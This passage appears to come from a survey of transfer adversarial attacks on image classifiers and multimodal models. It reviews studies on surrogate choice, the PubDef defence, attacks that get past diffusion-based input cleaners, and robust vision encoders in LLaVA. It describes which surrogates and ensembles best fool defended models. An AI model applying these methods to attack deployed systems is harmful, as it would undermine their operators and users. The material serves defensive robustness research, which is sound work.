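Fenaux and colleagues asked whether attackers benefit from knowing that a model is defended. They excluded nine of their 190 models because these failed to run with at least one attack. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and 163 as targets. They ran nine untargeted attacks, with perturbation budgets of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

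Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. These are the targets' average error rates on ImageNet under one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, which combines variance tuning with momentum.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

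The researchers treat the table as a game in which the attacker picks a row to raise the error rate and the defender picks a column to lower it. If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. If both sides choose in secret, the defender's best plan is to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The attacker then can't reliably match the surrogate to the defender's model, and the expected error rate is 36.1%, about 0.3 percentage points lower than with disclosure.

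Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure caused a loss of 0.02 to 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and no loss in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

These losses are very small, but disclosure cannot help the defender in this game, because a defender who must announce a single choice can never do better than one who may randomise in secret, as Fenaux and colleagues acknowledge. The result doesn't favour keeping the whole policy secret either. In a zero-sum game like this one, the defender could publish the 21.5% figure without doing any worse, as long as it hid which model it chose each time.

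The attacker in the game must also choose between defended and undefended surrogates, but a real attacker could combine both in one ensemble. If that ensemble did nearly as well against each type of target as the matching surrogate does, secrecy would help the defender even less.

More importantly, earlier tests underestimated attacks on defended models because they used only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by 4.6 points, while the best one with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points.

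### Testing a model against a sample of surrogates

A company that wants to estimate its risk can't try every public model and attack. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing with a few surrogates, some similar to the company's model and some dissimilar. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which gives a score from 0 to 1. The tester feeds the same images to two networks, measures the similarity between internal responses to each pair of images within each network, and compares the two sets of measurements.

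Most pairs of convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, so Cox and Bunzel suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as similar and below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They propose testing with at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more, including at least one from each group. A regression would then turn the results into a risk estimate. They report no experiments, so it isn't known how well such estimates predict attacks from models outside the sample.

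Including dissimilar surrogates makes sense, given how much the choice of encoders mattered in the attacks on Claude 3.7. But CKA may not capture the differences that matter most. The results from RobustBench models suggest that a tester should at least include both ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates, whatever their CKA scores.

No finite set of tests of this kind can set an upper limit on the risk. If attacks made with one surrogate fool the model on 30% of images, an attacker can do at least that well, and a surrogate outside the set might do better. A statistical upper limit would require surrogates drawn at random from a known population. If five such surrogates all failed an agreed test, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of the population would pass it. With 24 surrogates, the limit would be about 12%.

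Even that reasoning fails in practice. The proposal selects surrogates by similarity instead of sampling them at random, and an attacker will look for the best surrogate, not a typical one. Ensembles make the problem much larger, because 24 models can form 10,626 different ensembles of four. New public models also keep appearing after the test.

Cox and Bunzel agree that full coverage is infeasible. One of their arguments is that a related problem, fitting a simple classifier to data with outliers, is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. This doesn't establish much about transfer attacks, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it. The tests are still useful for comparing two versions of a product, or for finding a surrogate whose attacks break it.

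### Training against public surrogates

Sitawarin and colleagues use public models to build a defence called PubDef. In ordinary adversarial training, the altered images come from attacks on the network being trained, so the defender has to keep making new ones. With PubDef, the defender makes them in advance by attacking a few public models, then trains a new network to classify both the altered and the original images correctly. They estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef training take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

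The defender starts with one public model from each of four groups:

- ordinary models
- models trained against perturbations with a limit on each pixel (the usual budget, ε)
- models trained against perturbations with a limit on their total size (the L₂ norm)
- models trained to cope with corruption such as noise and blur.

The L₂ group had too few public models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so PubDef used three source models on those datasets instead of four. If an attack from another model in the same group is much stronger, the defender can use that model as the source instead.

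The researchers then tested PubDef against 264 attacks, using 11 algorithms on each of the 24 public models. The table gives accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
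| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

The paper's text gives the last figure as 62.3%. An accuracy of exactly 0% is suspiciously low for transfer from a single surrogate, so one of the 24 surrogates may have been nearly identical to the undefended model. The comparison with adversarial training is more informative. PubDef was 27 points more accurate under attack on ImageNet and lost less than 2 points on unaltered images.

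Training covered one attack algorithm and three or four public models, but most of the protection carried over to attacks not used in training. On ImageNet, accuracy was 70.6% under the worst attack used in training and 63.0% under the worst of all 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the same gap was only 1.7 points.

PubDef's accuracy under attack depended far more on which source models it trained on than on how many. Going from 4 source models to 8, 12 or 24 raised it by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much. Leaving out the L₂ model lowered accuracy under attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption model lowered it by 31.7. The 24 public models all belong to groups that the defender knew about, and an attacker using a surrogate from an unfamiliar group might cause a similar loss.

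Sitawarin and colleagues tested only three ensembles, each with one model from each of the four groups, and ran all 11 algorithms on them. The most damaging of these 33 attacks left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91.7%, so it did less harm than the best single-surrogate attack. The ensembles averaged logits, which may have let some members dominate, and the single-surrogate attacker had eight times as many attacks to choose from. Nobody has shown how accurate PubDef remains against 20 or 64 surrogates, newer ensemble methods, or an attacker who submits several different images in the hope that one works.

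PubDef also fails outside its intended conditions. An attacker with access to its weights can reduce its accuracy to 0%. An attack using 1,000 queries reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 8.8%. Adding random noise to the inputs kept accuracy under this attack at 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7 points. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence. A copy of PubDef itself would be an obvious choice, since the method and code are public. This may be the most serious attack, but they exclude it by assuming that the attacker can't train a network.

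### Robust models as surrogates

Publishing a robust model gives others a defence but also gives attackers a new surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures with one method and compared them with ordinary versions. For the transfer tests, they used both versions of four small architectures as surrogates and both versions of eight larger ones as targets. The attacks were untargeted and used 2,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

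The table below compares these results with Fenaux and colleagues' ImageNet averages over nine attacks at 4/255. Both columns give the target's error rate, which includes mistakes it would have made without an attack.

| Surrogate and target | Fenaux and colleagues, 4/255 | Awad and colleagues, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 32.4% | 73.4% |
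| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 30.0% | 51.9% |
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 32.6% | 86.8% |

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better than ordinary ones against robust targets. At 16/255 the difference was 35 points. Mistakes the targets make without an attack can't explain it, because both kinds of surrogate were tested on the same targets. Part of the difference may exist because Awad and colleagues trained every robust model with the same method, which probably made the surrogates more like the targets than downloaded models would be.

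The two studies disagree about which surrogate is better for ordinary targets, and the budget is a likely reason. Robust networks respond to larger, more meaningful features, such as the outline of an object, and a small budget may be too small to change them. Wang and colleagues found a similar split. At 4/255, images made on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version only 5.6% of the time. At 16/255, even a basic attack without momentum fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time when the surrogate was a robust Swin transformer. The same attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three classifiers 6.2% of the time.

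Wang and colleagues argue that tests at 16/255 overstate transfer, because changes that large can damage an image without exploiting any shared weakness. But attacks using the ordinary ResNet-50 had very little success with the same budget, so size alone can't explain the transfer. An attacker who can use 16/255 also has no reason to care why the image works.

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the risk to robust classifiers was small. Attacks crafted on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, counting only images that every model had classified correctly.

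Defences that clean the image did much worse. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 through a fast diffusion-based cleaner, averaging the gradient over several random runs. They then tested the images on the same ResNet-50 behind eight other cleaners, including JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attack succeeded 58% to 96% of the time, averaging 79.5%, compared with an average of 16.5% for an attack that did not account for the cleaners.

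In every case the attacker had the exact classifier behind the cleaner, so these rates apply to a product that puts a secret cleaner in front of a public model. They would probably be lower with a private classifier. But having the classifier wasn't enough by itself. When the surrogate cleaner was a simple averaging filter, success rates were below 10% against DiffPure and two other diffusion-based cleaners. One surrogate that includes the right kind of defence can therefore help an attacker a great deal.

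Withholding robust models would also harm defenders. PubDef relies on public robust models for its training images and loses much of its protection without them.

### Robust encoders in multimodal models

A multimodal model can use an adversarially trained vision encoder in place of ordinary CLIP. Most earlier robust encoders were fine-tuned to stay close to CLIP's embeddings so developers could swap them into an existing model. Malik and colleagues instead trained LLaVA with encoders that other researchers had adversarially trained from the start on a very large set of captioned images.

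They tested the resulting models with SSA-CWA, the attack from the 64-model experiment, using five surrogate encoders (three vision transformers, a ConvNeXt and SigLIP). The untargeted attack ran for 50 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255. GPT-4 judged whether each model's description still named the main object. The two models with the new encoders named it correctly 10 to 12 points more often than the closest earlier robust model.

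That lead comes from only 100 images, so part of it could be chance. The five surrogates also appear to be ordinary encoders, which tend to be poor surrogates for robust targets. A larger ensemble, or one that included a robust encoder, would be a harder test. Malik and colleagues didn't vary the number of surrogates.

The encoders are public, so an attacker might well have the exact one that a product uses. The closest test of this case gave the attacker full access to the multimodal model, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The paper calls this attack "APGD-Ensemble", but it uses no ensemble of surrogates. The average caption score fell from 100 to 1 with ordinary CLIP, from 88 to 13 with FARE, and from 96 to 42 with one of the new encoders. Training the rest of the model on adversarial images as well raised the last score to 43. The same training with ordinary CLIP did not help, and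 it nearly halved the score on unaltered images.

Adding a second encoder to the product didn't help either. At 4/255, where the attacker again had full access, LLaVA scored 93 on one captioning test with a robust encoder and 12 with CLIP. With both encoders it scored 18, because the attacker could still exploit the weaker one.
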